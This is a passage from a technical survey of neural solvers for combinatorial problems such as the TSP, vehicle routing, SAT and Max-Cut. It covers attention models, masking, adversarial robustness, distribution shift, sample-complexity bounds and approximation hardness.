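The training examples for up to 20 cities were optimal tours from the exact 1962 algorithm, whose running time grows as n²2ⁿ for n cities. A network trained on 5 to 20 cities produced 20-city tours with an average length of 3.88, compared with an optimal average of 3.83. However, the formula allows the network to repeat a city or leave one out. Above 20 cities, the network failed to produce a valid tour for at least 10% of instances until Vinyals and colleagues restricted its output to valid tours.

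Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018), in *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, built that restriction into every step and did away with solved examples. Their attention model is a transformer that turns each city's coordinates into a vector of 128 numbers. At each step it combines the average of these vectors with those of the first and the latest city into a query q, and compares the query with a key kⱼ for each city:

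uⱼ = 10 · tanh(q · kⱼ / √128) if city j is unvisited, and uⱼ = −∞ if the tour has already visited it

After softmax, a score of −∞ becomes a probability of zero. This is called masking. The probability of a whole tour π for an instance s is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

p(π | s) = p(π₁ | s) · p(π₂ | s, π₁) · … · p(πₙ | s, π₁, …, πₙ₋₁)

The amount of computation again grows roughly as n², because the transformer compares every city with every other in each of its three layers and then scores up to n cities at each of n steps.

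A small instance with four cities shows how this works. North and South each lie 5 km from the centre of the map, and East and West each lie 12 km from it. North and South are therefore 10 km apart, East and West are 24 km apart, and every other pair is 13 km apart. In place of a trained network, this example uses a simple rule that scores each city as minus its distance from the current one.

1. The tour starts at North, which the mask now hides. South scores −10 and East and West −13 each, so the probabilities are 91%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The most probable choice is South.
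2. At South, the mask hides North and South. East and West are equally far away and get 50% each. Say the tour goes to East.
3. Only West is left. It gets 100%, although it is 24 km away.
4. The tour returns to North, for a total of 10 + 13 + 24 + 13 = 60 km.

The shortest tour is North, East, South, West, at 52 km, so this one has a gap of 15%. Always taking the most probable city is called greedy decoding. The alternative is to build many tours by drawing each city at random according to the probabilities, and keep the shortest. A tour built this way is the 52 km tour, in either direction, about 9% of the time, and a set of ten includes it about 61% of the time.

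To train the attention model, Kool and colleagues used reinforcement learning, where the only feedback is the length of the tours the network produces. The loss is the expected length, and its gradient (the direction in which a change of weights increases it fastest) is

∇loss = E[(L(π) − b(s)) · ∇ log p(π | s)]

Here E is the average over tours π drawn from the network, and L(π) is the length of π. The baseline b(s) is the length of the greedy tour from the best earlier version of the network. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. For a network that started with the scores above, the baseline would be 60. Drawing the 52 km tour gives 52 − 60 = −8, so the update makes every choice in that tour more probable, including going to East first. Drawing another 60 km tour gives 60 − 60 = 0, so the weights don't change.

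The network was trained on 128 million random instances in total. Its greedy tours had average gaps of 0.34% for 20 cities, 1.76% for 50 and 4.53% for 100. Keeping the best of 1,280 sampled tours reduced these to 0.08%, 0.52% and 2.26%. For 10,000 instances of 100 cities, this sampling took an hour on one graphics processor. Concorde solved the same number to optimality in three minutes on a machine with 32 virtual processors. Kool and colleagues wanted a method that also works for routing problems without a good specialised solver, and did not aim to beat Concorde.

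Trained networks of this kind do better than the nearest-city rule in the example, and there is some evidence of how they do it. In *Probing Neural Combinatorial Optimization Models*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) fitted simple linear models to the vectors inside the attention model and two of its successors. The linear models had to separate the next city of the optimal tour from a city that looks attractive only because it is close. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored about 0.5 with vectors from before the attention layers and 0.83 to 0.86 with vectors from after them.

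### Deadlines that a mask cannot enforce

In the plain TSP, masking guarantees a valid tour even if the network's weights are random. Any unvisited city can come next, and after n steps the tour includes each city exactly once.

This guarantee no longer holds when customers have time windows. Suppose a van leaves North at minute 0, covers 1 km a minute and must reach both East and West by minute 40. The order North, East, West, South works, because the van reaches East at minute 13 and West at minute 37, then South at minute 50. If the van goes to South first, it arrives at minute 10 and could reach either East or West at minute 23. A mask that hides only the cities already out of reach therefore hides neither. But the drive between them takes 24 minutes, so the van would reach the second at minute 47, after the deadline.

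A mask that rules out every dead end of this kind would have to determine whether some order of the remaining cities meets all the deadlines. If all cities and the return to the start share one deadline L, a feasible tour exists exactly when some tour is no longer than L, which is the yes/no version of the TSP. Even finding a feasible tour is therefore NP-hard. Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* that computing an exact mask is NP-hard too.

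Their own method, Construct-and-Refine (CaR), lets the first network make mistakes and trains a second one to repair them. The first network builds several tours, and the second changes them, usually over 5 to 20 steps. Both learn to minimize an objective that adds total lateness and the number of late stops to the tour length. The first network also learns from the best repaired tours. Bi and colleagues tested CaR on 10,000 instances of each size with hard time windows. The table gives the share of instances for which each solver found no feasible tour.

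| Solver | 50 cities | 100 cities | Total time, 100 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| POMO, a successor of the attention model | 100% | 100% | 14 seconds |
| POMO trained with a penalty for lateness | 37.27% | 38.22% | 14 seconds |
| The same with PIP, a learned approximate mask | 2.67% | 6.96% | 32 seconds |
| CaR with PIP and 20 repair steps | 0.00% | 0.02% | 2.4 minutes |
| LKH-3, a conventional heuristic, 100 trials | 11.88% | 31.05% | 27 minutes |
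| LKH-3, 10,000 trials | 0.12% | 0.13% | 1.4 days |

Training the two networks together seems to matter. When Bi and colleagues combined separately trained networks, the better of two versions found no feasible solution for 0.79% of the 50-city instances.

CaR's failure rates are low, but they are averages over instances drawn from one random distribution. When trained on loose time windows and tested on tight ones, CaR failed on 3.52% of 100-city instances and PIP on 31.37%. When either solver fails, the user doesn't learn whether a feasible tour exists. Optimality gaps can also mislead, because Bi and colleagues average tour lengths only over the instances for which a solver found a feasible tour. OR-Tools, Google's conventional solver, has a gap of almost zero on the 50-city instances but found no feasible tour for 66% of them.

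Even a mask that is easy to compute can make a network's solutions worse. Bi and colleagues also studied a delivery problem that combines vehicle capacities, returns, route limits and time windows. The strict mask hid more than 60% of the customers, which made it harder for the network to learn good routes. With this mask, POMO's routes for 100 customers were 7.0% longer than those of OR-Tools. After the masks were removed and POMO was trained with penalties, its routes were 1.6% shorter than those of OR-Tools.

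### Scoring every edge at once

In a one-shot network, a GNN takes the cities and their distances and scores every pair of cities in a single pass. Each score estimates the probability that the shortest tour contains the edge between those two cities. Training compares these scores with the edges of known optimal tours. Each layer processes every pair, which takes about n² operations for n cities, or about kn if the designer links each city only to its k nearest neighbours. A graphics processor can calculate all the scores in parallel, whereas a network that builds a tour step by step must finish each step before starting the next.

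The scores must still be converted into a solution, because the network outputs each one without information about which other edges will be in the tour. MIS shows the difficulty most clearly. In a ring of four vertices, the largest independent sets are the two pairs of opposite vertices. A standard GNN cannot distinguish the four vertices, so it gives them all the same score, and a cut-off then selects either all four or none.

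A separate procedure, the decoder, turns the scores into a solution. For MIS, it can go through the vertices from the highest score to the lowest and add each one that has no neighbour in the set so far. On the ring, whichever vertex it adds first, it skips the two neighbours and adds the opposite vertex, which gives an optimal solution. For the TSP, a greedy decoder moves from each city along the highest-scoring edge to an unvisited one. Beam search instead keeps a fixed number of the best partial tours at every step. Both methods produce a valid tour for the same reason masking does, and time windows cause the same problem.

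One-shot networks are fast, but their tours can be poor. Kool and colleagues cite a 2017 network whose edge scores, decoded with beam search, gave a gap of 2.7% on only 20 cities, worse than the step-by-step networks of the time. *Reinforcement Learning-based Non-Autoregressive Solver for Traveling Salesman Problems*, a 2023 paper on one-shot networks, reports that the tours are especially weak when test instances differ from the training instances in size or distribution. Min and Gomes (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics*, list a gap of 1.48% on 100 cities and 59% on 200 for an edge-scoring network from 2019.

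Diffusion models replace the single pass with several. During training, the designer takes the edges of an optimal tour, adds or removes some at random, and trains a GNN to recover the original tour. To solve a new instance, the network starts from a random set of edges and corrects it over repeated passes. Each pass takes the current set of edges as input, so the network can adjust its choices to one another. The random start also breaks ties like the one in the ring, just as noise did for Hopfield and Tank. The computation required is that of one pass multiplied by the number of passes, and the output still needs a decoder. DIFUSCO, which Zhang and colleagues also probed, is one such solver.

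### Training without solved examples

Reinforcement learning needs no solved examples, but its gradient estimates can be very noisy, because they depend on which solutions the network happens to draw. Another option is to write the goal as a smooth function of the network's scores and compute the gradient directly. For MIS, with a score pᵢ between 0 and 1 for each vertex, one such loss is

loss = −Σ pᵢ + β Σ pᵢpⱼ

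where the second sum runs over the edges. The first sum rewards large sets, the second penalises neighbours that are both in the set, and β sets the balance. This is an energy function like Hopfield and Tank's. They minimised theirs afresh for each instance, whereas training adjusts one set of weights to make the loss low on average over many instances. A new instance then needs only one pass.

The competition between the terms also returns. Soleymani, Karalias and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast Neural Combinatorial Optimization via Parallel Oracles* that losses with penalties may need extra tuning and a separate rounding step to reach a feasible solution. For some of these losses, a low value also guarantees something about the quality of the rounded solution, but most provide no such guarantee.

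Min and Gomes avoid penalties in their TSP loss. They start from the fixed tour 1 → 2 → … → n → 1, written as a table S with a 1 wherever one position follows another. A permutation P assigns the cities to the positions, and the length of the resulting tour is the sum of d(x, y) · (P S Pᵀ)(x, y) over all pairs of cities. Since a permutation cannot change gradually, they train with a soft version T, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. A procedure called Sinkhorn normalisation rescales the rows and columns of the network's output in turn until they all add up to approximately 1. The loss is then

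loss = Σ d(x, y) · (T S Tᵀ)(x, y)

For symmetric distances, this is the distance term in Hopfield and Tank's energy with D = 1. Their other three terms are unnecessary because the rescaling handles the row and column constraints. After training, the Hungarian algorithm finds the permutation that best matches the scores in about n³ steps. Every permutation is a tour, so the output is always valid.

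Min and Gomes trained a separate network for each number of cities, on 1.5 to 5 million random instances. A single pass gave average gaps of 5.55% for 100 cities, 9.18% for 200 and 13.30% for 500. On a graphics processor handling 512 instances at a time, it took 0.34 milliseconds per instance for 100 cities, while Concorde took 0.21 seconds to find an optimal tour. Always going to the nearest unvisited city gave gaps of about 25%. Running several saved versions of the network, with random parts switched off, and keeping the shortest tour reduced the gaps to 4.39%, 8.25% and 12.11%. At 500 cities, the single pass had the same average gap as Christofides' algorithm, which took about a thousand times as long in their comparison. Christofides' algorithm has a proved approximation ratio of 1.5 whenever no detour is shorter than the direct route, but the network has no proved ratio. Its average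 gaps were measured on cities placed uniformly at random in a square, as in training.

Soleymani and colleagues guarantee feasibility for a wider range of problems. Their network outputs several lists of weights, with one weight per decision variable. For each list, a conventional algorithm, which they call an oracle, returns the feasible solution with the highest total weight. If the task is to pick k vertices, for example, the oracle picks the k with the largest weights. The solver then returns the best of these solutions according to the true objective.

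An oracle's answer stays the same under small changes to the weights and then jumps, so it gives no useful gradient. During training, Soleymani and colleagues therefore mix the candidates in proportions that bring the mixture as close as possible to the average of the weight lists. These proportions change smoothly, and the loss is the average value of the candidates in those proportions. The method handled graphs with millions of vertices on problems such as splitting a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. But it depends on a fast oracle. If the feasible solutions are tours and the weights belong to edges, the oracle has to find the tour with the highest total weight, which is itself the TSP.

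### What a single pass leaves out

The length of the returned tour is an upper bound on the optimal length. None of these networks produces a lower bound like the one the RAND team used in 1954, so a user with only the tour cannot tell whether it is 1% or 30% longer than the optimum.

The network's probabilities don't show how close a tour is to optimal. In the four-city example, the first wrong step had a probability of 91%, and the worst edge in the tour had 100% because the mask had excluded every other option. Sampling many tours is a limited check, since a thousand tours of similar length could all be far from optimal. Infeasible answers are easy to detect, but poor feasible answers look the same as good ones.

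A network that builds a tour step by step also cannot undo a choice. Kool and colleagues write that once the model has built part of a tour, "it cannot be changed". The extra distance from going to South first shows up only two steps later, when West is the only city left. A greedy decoder for edge scores cannot undo its choices either. The fix is easy in this case, because swapping South and East in the finished tour shortens it from 60 km to 52 km. But a program has to try that swap and compare the lengths, which is already a form of search.

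## Why good results on training-like instances do not cover the worst case

Most of the gaps and failure rates in the previous section are averages over random instances from the same source as the training set. Such an average can be very accurate for that source, but it is a poor guide to other instances. A network can fail on an instance that differs only slightly from those it handles well.

### What a clean test proves

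Suppose a solver is tested on N instances and never fails, where a failure might be a tour more than 5% too long or no feasible tour at all. If the solver's true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e^(−pN). At p = 3/N that is e⁻³, or about 5%, and it is lower for any higher p. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/N. For 10,000 instances the limit is 0.03%, which applies, for example, to CaR's result of no failures on 50-city instances with time windows. The calculation assumes that the instances are independent draws and that nobody adjusts the solver after looking at the results.

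A limit on a solver's failure rate applies over many draws, so users can't tell from it whether the solver will work on the instance they have. Suppose the solver fails on every instance with some unusual feature, and one in 5,000 instances drawn from the training distribution has it. A test on 10,000 such draws has a 13.5% chance of including no instance with the feature. If all of a user's instances have the feature, the solver will fail on every one.

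The limit also holds only for the source that supplied the test instances. If a new source produces no instance more than 100 times as often as the old one, the failure rate is at most 100 times the old limit, or 3%. But the factor can be far larger than 100. If two towns together cover a tenth of a square map, a generator that places 100 cities at random in the square puts them all inside those towns with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. A firm that delivers only in the two towns has such a map every day, but a test set from the generator will almost certainly never contain one.

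### How many training instances are enough

Results on the training instances themselves need a different calculation, because training picks the weights that do best on exactly those instances. Balcan (2020), in *Data-driven Algorithm Design*, surveys the theory. A designer has a family of algorithms with adjustable parameters and m training instances, drawn independently from one fixed distribution. Each algorithm's score on an instance lies between 0 and H. With probability at least 1 − δ, every algorithm in the family has an average training score within ε of its true average on the distribution, if the number of training instances is at least

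m = O((H²/ε²) · (d + ln(1/δ)))

where O hides a constant factor. Halving the error ε takes four times as many instances.

The number d is the family's pseudo-dimension, which measures how easily the family can fit coincidences. It is the size of the largest set of instances on which the family can fit any pattern, even a meaningless one. This means that each instance can be given a fixed target score so that, for every way of dividing the set in two, some parameter setting beats the targets on every instance in one part and on none in the other.

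In Balcan's main example, the knapsack problem, d is small. The problem, which is also NP-hard, is to fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. A simple heuristic gives an item of value v and size s the score v/s^ρ and packs items in order of score while they fit. The score is the item's value when ρ = 0 and its value per unit of size when ρ = 1. As ρ grows, any two items swap places at most once. For example, an item worth 60 with size 10 overtakes one worth 100 with size 20 at ρ ≈ 0.74. With n items there are at most n(n − 1)/2 swaps, so varying ρ gives at most n² different results on one instance and at most n²m combinations of results on m instances. Fitting every pattern on m instances requires 2ᵐ combinations. For n = 100, 2ᵐ is larger than 10,000m once m reaches 18, so d is at most 17.

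Neural networks have far more parameters. Balcan and co-authors extended the counting argument in *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* (2019) to algorithms whose score is a piecewise function of the parameters, with each piece having a simple form. *Sample Complexity of Algorithm Selection Using Neural Networks* (2024) derives bounds for networks that choose an algorithm for each instance, and *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming* (2025) derives them for networks that guide an exact solver's decisions.

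These bounds require a lot of data for large networks, since d typically grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. If d is a million and ε is 1% of H, the formula gives 10 billion instances before multiplying by the hidden constant. Kool and colleagues trained their attention model on 128 million. A separate test set can be much smaller, because the number of instances needed to test a single fixed solver does not depend on d. About 18,000 fresh instances are enough to estimate its average score to within 1% of H with 95% confidence.

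The theory holds for any distribution, as long as future instances come from the same one as the training instances. Even then, it only makes the solver's average performance predictable, and that average may be bad.

### Generated examples are easier examples

A network that learns from solved examples needs many of them, and exact solvers are slow, so designers often write a generator that produces each instance together with its answer. To make a satisfiable formula, the generator can pick an assignment and then write only clauses that the assignment satisfies. To make an unsatisfiable formula, it can start with a few contradictory clauses and add others.

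Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved a limit on this shortcut. If NP ≠ coNP, then for any NP-hard yes/no problem and any randomised polynomial-time generator that labels its instances correctly, deciding the answers for the instances the generator can produce is not NP-hard.

Their proof uses the generator's random bits as a certificate. Suppose the generator produced the formula w with the label "unsatisfiable". Anyone who has the random bits can use them to rerun the generator, check that it produces w again, and read the label. The generator runs in polynomial time, so it uses only polynomially many bits, and the check also takes polynomial time. The same check works for the label "satisfiable", so both answers have short certificates and the task is in NP ∩ coNP. If NP ≠ coNP, no NP-hard problem is in that class. Bruck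 and Goodman's argument about Hopfield networks had the same structure, with the network's final state as the certificate.

The generator therefore can never produce some instances, however long it runs. If it could produce every unsatisfiable formula, they would all have short proofs. The generated task is "easier" only in a limited sense, because a problem in NP ∩ coNP may still have no polynomial-time algorithm. But the task can also be trivial. Yehuda and colleagues construct an artificial NP-hard problem in which, for long inputs from any efficient generator, the first bit almost always reveals the answer. They suspect that many natural problems have milder versions of this flaw.

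Yehuda and colleagues also ran an experiment on query containment, an NP-complete problem about databases. The task is to decide whether every result of one query is also a result of another, whatever the database contains. For example, "customers who bought tea and coffee" is contained in "customers who bought tea". The researchers drew pairs of queries from a distribution tuned so that containment held for about half, and labelled them with a theorem prover. They then made 99 more pairs from each one by rewriting it in ways that preserve the answer, such as making the narrower query even narrower.

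Five recurrent networks, each trained on 15 million such pairs, reached an average accuracy of 94.2% on 500,000 new pairs made in the same way. Yehuda and colleagues then tested the networks on two sets that they had labelled entirely with an exact solver. On the first, all 537,477,120 pairs in which each query has two conditions, accuracy dropped, even though always answering "not contained" would have scored above 90%. It dropped further on the second, 250,000 balanced pairs with ten conditions in one query and eight in the other. Those queries were the longest in the training range, so length may explain part of the second drop. The experiment shows that a test set made by the training generator can overstate accuracy on other pairs, but it can't confirm the theorem, which concerns instances of unlimited size.

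The theorem does not apply to labels from an exact solver, such as those Vinyals and colleagues used, but a slow solver can label only a tiny sample of the possible instances. Yehuda and colleagues point out that the theorem also does not limit what a network could learn from better data, and that solving an easier sub-problem may be enough for an application.

Reinforcement learning and the unsupervised losses of the previous section use no labels, so the theorem doesn't cover them either. A generator that only has to produce instances can be both fast and complete. For example, flipping a coin for every possible edge gives every graph a non-zero probability. But if P ≠ NP, the trained network still fails on some instances, and the generator may produce them so rarely that training never includes one. Testing also has the labeling problem, because measuring an optimality gap requires knowing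 the optimum. The tester must either run an exact solver or use a generator that supplies optimal solutions. The theorem's argument applies to such a generator, because its random bits certify that the solution is optimal.

### Small changes chosen to cause errors

Random tests rarely find rare failures, but a search can look for them. It is hard to know the correct answer for each instance the search tries without running an exact solver every time. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, solved this by changing instances only in ways that leave the correct answer known.

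For a satisfiable formula they start from one satisfying assignment and may add or delete literals as long as every clause keeps a literal that is true under it. Stephen Cook's example formula,

(P ∨ Q ∨ R) ∧ (¬P ∨ Q ∨ ¬R) ∧ (P ∨ ¬Q ∨ S) ∧ (¬P ∨ ¬R ∨ ¬S),

is true when P and Q are true and R and S are false. The search may delete Q from the second clause, because ¬R is still true there. It may not delete P from the third, where both remaining literals would be false. An unsatisfiable formula stays unsatisfiable when it loses literals (but no whole clause) or gains clauses.

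For the TSP they add cities. Inserting a new city Z between two others lengthens the tour by a detour that depends on those two cities. If the pair with the smallest detour, among all pairs of cities, are neighbours on the optimal tour, then inserting Z between them gives the new optimal tour. Any shorter tour would include a detour at least as large, so removing Z from it would leave a tour of the old cities shorter than the optimum. In the earlier four-city example, a new city halfway between North and East adds no distance, so the 52 km tour remains optimal.

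Geisler and colleagues tested NeuroSAT, a GNN that only answers whether a formula is satisfiable. They represented each literal's presence in a clause as a value between 0 and 1, shifted these values for up to 500 steps in the direction that increased the network's error, and then rounded them to get an ordinary formula. They could change 5% of the literals or, for some unsatisfiable formulas, add 25% more clauses. Half of the test formulas were satisfiable, so guessing would score 50%.

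| Test formulas | Accuracy, 10–40 variables | Accuracy, 50–100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 89.1% | 81.1% |
| Changed at random | 86.4% | 78.6% |
| Changed to cause errors | 50.0% | 39.4% |
| Changed to cause errors, after adversarial training | 54.0% | 44.4% |

The network was weakest on satisfiable formulas. The search could reduce its accuracy on them to below 20%, and changing just 0.2% of the literals could reduce it to below 50%. The network was trained only on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, so those in the last column were also larger than any it had seen in training.

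On the TSP the damage was smaller. Five extra cities raised the gap of a network that scores edges to more than 2% on 20-city instances, which is poor for so few cities but still leaves a usable tour. A network that decides whether a tour below a given length exists did worse. The search made it answer wrongly in most cases where such a tour did exist, and a wrong answer is not usable in the way a slightly longer tour is.

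The search shows that instances NeuroSAT handles badly lie very close to ordinary ones. These accuracies don't estimate how often NeuroSAT would fail in use, because the search had access to the network's weights and picked the worst change it could find. Random changes of the same size lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*, note that there may be no real attacker in this field, and use "attacker" to mean any method that finds instances a network handles badly.

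When Geisler and colleagues continued training with altered formulas included (last row of the table), accuracy on ordinary formulas rose slightly, to 89.6% and 82.7%, but accuracy under attack recovered by only four or five points. They argue that accuracy and robustness need not conflict here, because every altered formula has a correct label and a sufficiently expressive network could get them all right. Such a network exists for any finite collection of formulas, but it may have to be enormous. Zhou and colleagues did find a conflict in practice for a single POMO network on the TSP. Adversarial training improved its tours on altered instances but made them worse on ordinary ones. Training several networks together, each on the instances that suited it, improved results on both kinds of instance.

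### Different maps and different constraints

Ordinary changes of distribution also worsen learned solvers' results. *MixRoute* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 179 test sets that differ from the usual uniform maps in customer locations, demands, vehicle capacity or time windows. Every instance has 100 customers, so the effect of a new kind of instance is not mixed with the effect of a larger one. The sets include the TSP and the capacitated vehicle routing problem (CVRP), in which several vehicles with limited loads deliver from one depot.

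The table gives average gaps relative to LKH-3, which was limited to 100 trials. A negative gap means that the network's routes were shorter. POMO and MixRoute learned only from uniform maps, and AMDKD-POMO learned from three kinds of map.

| Network | TSP, uniform | TSP, clustered | TSP, all maps | CVRP, uniform | CVRP, other capacities | CVRP, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMO | 0.88% | 3.89% | 1.70% | −0.93% | 8.34% | 2.83% |
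| AMDKD-POMO | 1.02% | 1.12% | 1.05% | −0.83% | 5.53% | 1.41% |
| MixRoute | 0.54% | 2.12% | 0.87% | −1.03% | 3.36% | 0.72% |

POMO's gap on the TSP more than quadruples when the cities form clusters. Changing the vehicle capacity has a larger effect, partly because the network receives each customer's demand as a fraction of a full load. Raising the capacity from 20 to 250 therefore shrinks the average input from 0.25 to 0.02.

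Training on three kinds of map removes almost all of the extra gap on clustered cities, but slightly increases the gap on uniform ones. It helps much less when the capacity changes, because that training did not vary capacity. Another network in the comparison was trained on many capacities. It had the lowest gap in the capacity column, 1.68%, but did worse than AMDKD-POMO on most of the unfamiliar maps. Wider training therefore helps mainly with the kinds of variation included in it.

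MixRoute changes the architecture instead. Networks of this type rescale their internal values after each layer, and MixRoute combines three ways of rescaling in proportions that depend on the instance. It recovers about half of the performance that POMO loses on clustered cities and on new capacities. But when Yi and colleagues changed the width of the time windows, MixRoute's gap was about 12.6%, against 7.7% for POMO. On CVRPLIB, a collection of benchmark instances with 15 to 1,000 customers, MixRoute reduced the gap from 11.80% to 7.94%, still far above every gap in the table's uniform columns. Part of the remaining gap comes from instance size.

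Larger networks also reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Efficient Decoder Scaling Strategy for Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) compares networks of several sizes, all trained on uniform 100-city maps. The largest had the smallest gap on every test set, but clustered maps remained the hardest. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in networks that balance two or three objectives, such as time and cost. These networks fell further behind a conventional solver as the test maps became less uniform. Adding deliberately hard instances to the training set improved results on unfamiliar distributions.

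How bad neural solvers look depends on what they are compared with. In *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers*, Ba, Lin and colleagues (2026) retested well-known networks with an emphasis on instances unlike the training data. Many of the networks did worse than rules as simple as always driving to the nearest unvisited customer.

### When only one distribution matters

A delivery firm that only needs good routes for its own customers can train a network on those customers. In *On Distributional Dependent Performance of Classical and Neural Routing Solvers*, Thyssens, Sentanoe and colleagues (2025) argue that learned solvers should be judged mainly by how well they fit the training distribution. To imitate such a firm, they fixed a pool of 200 to 10,000 locations and drew 100 of them for each instance. They retrained each network for each pool and gave it the same time per instance as the conventional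 heuristics.

With 50 seconds per instance, a version of POMO with added search beat HGS, a leading conventional heuristic for the CVRP, by 4.22% on one partly clustered pool. This margin is surprisingly large, because HGS and LKH-3 were within 0.22% of each other on that pool. On the other six pools, the best network's routes were 1.2% to 2.3% longer than those of HGS. On the TSP, the best networks came within 0.05% to 0.6% of LKH-3 but did not beat it at that time limit. Training on the fixed locations, rather than on new maps of the same general type, sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. Thyssens and colleagues conclude that conventional heuristics are more robust across distributions, while networks can compete on a distribution they have trained for.

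A firm that relies on a learned solver has to test it on its own data, which may be scarce. With one planning problem per working day, it collects about 250 instances a year. If the network fails on none of them, the 3/N rule gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1.2% on the failure rate, or three bad days a year. This bound is optimistic because successive days are not independent, and the firm may have new customers, larger vans or tighter deadlines next year.

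The performance of conventional heuristics also depends on the kind of instance. According to *On the Expressive Power of GNNs for Boolean Satisfiability* (2026), conflict-driven clause learning works well on industrial formulas, whose variables tend to form communities, while solvers that look ahead before each choice are better suited to random ones. Researchers often train learned SAT solvers on random formulas because these are easy to generate, even though industrial formulas have a very different structure. In routing, Yi and colleagues had to use HGS as the baseline because LKH-3 failed to find feasible solutions for many of their instances with time windows.

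More computing time often improves a conventional heuristic's poor results, as it did for LKH-3 in Bi and colleagues' tests with time windows. A network that builds one greedy tour returns the same tour no matter how much time it has. Sampling more tours helps only if the network assigns good tours a reasonable probability, which it may not do on an unfamiliar kind of instance.

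## Approximation guarantees that a network can carry

A worst-case guarantee requires a proof, since testing a solver cannot establish one. Approximation algorithms come with such a proof, and a network that carries out the same steps as one of them has the same approximation ratio. But the proof may apply only to particular weights, and training may find different ones.

### What classical algorithms prove

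A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and the problem is to find the smallest one. A simple algorithm picks any uncovered edge, adds both its ends to the cover, and repeats until no uncovered edge is left. The picked edges have no vertices in common, so every cover needs at least one vertex for each of them. The algorithm uses two for each, so its approximation ratio is 2.

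The vertices outside a cover form an independent set, so an exact algorithm for vertex cover also solves MIS. An approximation ratio for vertex cover, however, does not carry over to MIS. If a graph has 100 vertices and its smallest cover has 50, a cover of all 100 vertices is within a ratio of 2, but the independent set it leaves is empty.

Christofides' algorithm from 1976 has a ratio of 3/2 for the metric TSP, where no detour is shorter than the direct route. It works in three steps:

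1. Find the shortest network of roads that connects all the cities. It is no longer than the best tour, because a tour with one edge removed also connects them.
2. Some cities now have an odd number of roads. Join these in pairs as cheaply as possible. The best tour, shortened to visit only these cities, splits into two ways of pairing them, so the cheaper one costs at most half the tour.
3. Every city now has an even number of roads, so a round trip can use each road exactly once. Follow it and skip cities already visited, which never adds distance.

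*A (Slightly) Improved Approximation Algorithm for Metric TSP* (Karlin, Klein and Oveis Gharan, 2021) proves an approximation ratio about 10⁻³⁶ below 3/2.

Max-Cut is the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. Flipping a coin for each vertex cuts half the edges on average. Goemans and Williamson raised the guarantee to about 0.878 of the optimum in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming* (1995). If xᵢ is 1 when vertex i is in one group and −1 when it is in the other, then an edge between i and j contributes (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 to the cut, which is 1 if its ends are in different groups and 0 otherwise.

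Goemans and Williamson replaced each number with a vector of length 1 that can point in any direction in up to n dimensions. An edge whose two vectors form an angle θ contributes (1 − cos θ)/2. Every ordinary cut is still allowed, with the vectors for one side pointing in one direction and those for the other side pointing in the opposite direction, so the maximum of the relaxed problem is at least the size of the largest cut. The relaxed problem is a semidefinite program, which computers can solve to any desired accuracy in polynomial time.

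The algorithm then divides the space with a random plane through the origin and sorts the vertices into two groups by the side their vectors fall on. The plane separates the vectors at the two ends of an edge with probability θ/π, where θ is the angle between them. This probability is always at least 0.878 times (1 − cos θ)/2, the edge's contribution to the relaxed objective, and the ratio is lowest at about 134°. Summing over the edges shows that the average cut is at least 0.878 times the relaxed maximum, and therefore at least 0.878 times the largest cut.

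In a ring of five vertices, the largest cut has four edges. In the relaxation, the best vectors put neighbours 144° apart, so each edge contributes about 0.905 and the total is 4.52. A random plane separates each pair of neighbours with probability 0.8, so it cuts four edges on average. The relaxed maximum also certifies that a cut of four is optimal, because no cut can have more than 4.52 edges.

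### What no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee

If P ≠ NP, each of these problems has an approximation ratio that no polynomial-time algorithm can beat. In the table, ratios are above 1 for minimisation problems and below 1 for maximisation problems, except that the MIS row gives the factor by which the returned set may be too small.

| Problem | Best proved ratio | NP-hard to guarantee |
|---|---|---|
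| Metric TSP | Slightly below 3/2 | Anything below 123/122 |
| TSP with arbitrary distances | No constant | Any constant |
| Vertex cover | 2 | Any constant below 2 |
| Max-Cut | About 0.878 | Any constant above it |
| Max-3-SAT, three different variables per clause | 7/8 | Any constant above 7/8 |
| MIS on n vertices | Slightly better than n | n^(1−ε), for any ε > 0 |

The goal in Max-3-SAT is to find an assignment that satisfies as many clauses as possible. A random assignment satisfies 7/8 of them on average, because a clause with three different variables fails under only one of their eight settings. In *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results*, Johan Håstad (2001) proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a better ratio than 7/8 if P ≠ NP. His proof turns any formula into a Max-3-SAT instance. If the formula is satisfiable, some assignment satisfies every clause of the instance.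 Otherwise, no assignment satisfies more than, say, 88%. An algorithm with a ratio of 0.9 would satisfy at least 90% of the clauses in the first case and at most 88% in the second, so counting the satisfied clauses would decide SAT.

This argument does not depend on how the algorithm works. If a polynomial-time network achieved a ratio of 0.9 on every instance, anyone could decide SAT by running the reduction, giving the result to the network and counting the satisfied clauses. The circuit limits described earlier therefore apply to such a network as they do to one that solves SAT exactly. More training data or layers cannot change this as long as the running time stays polynomial.

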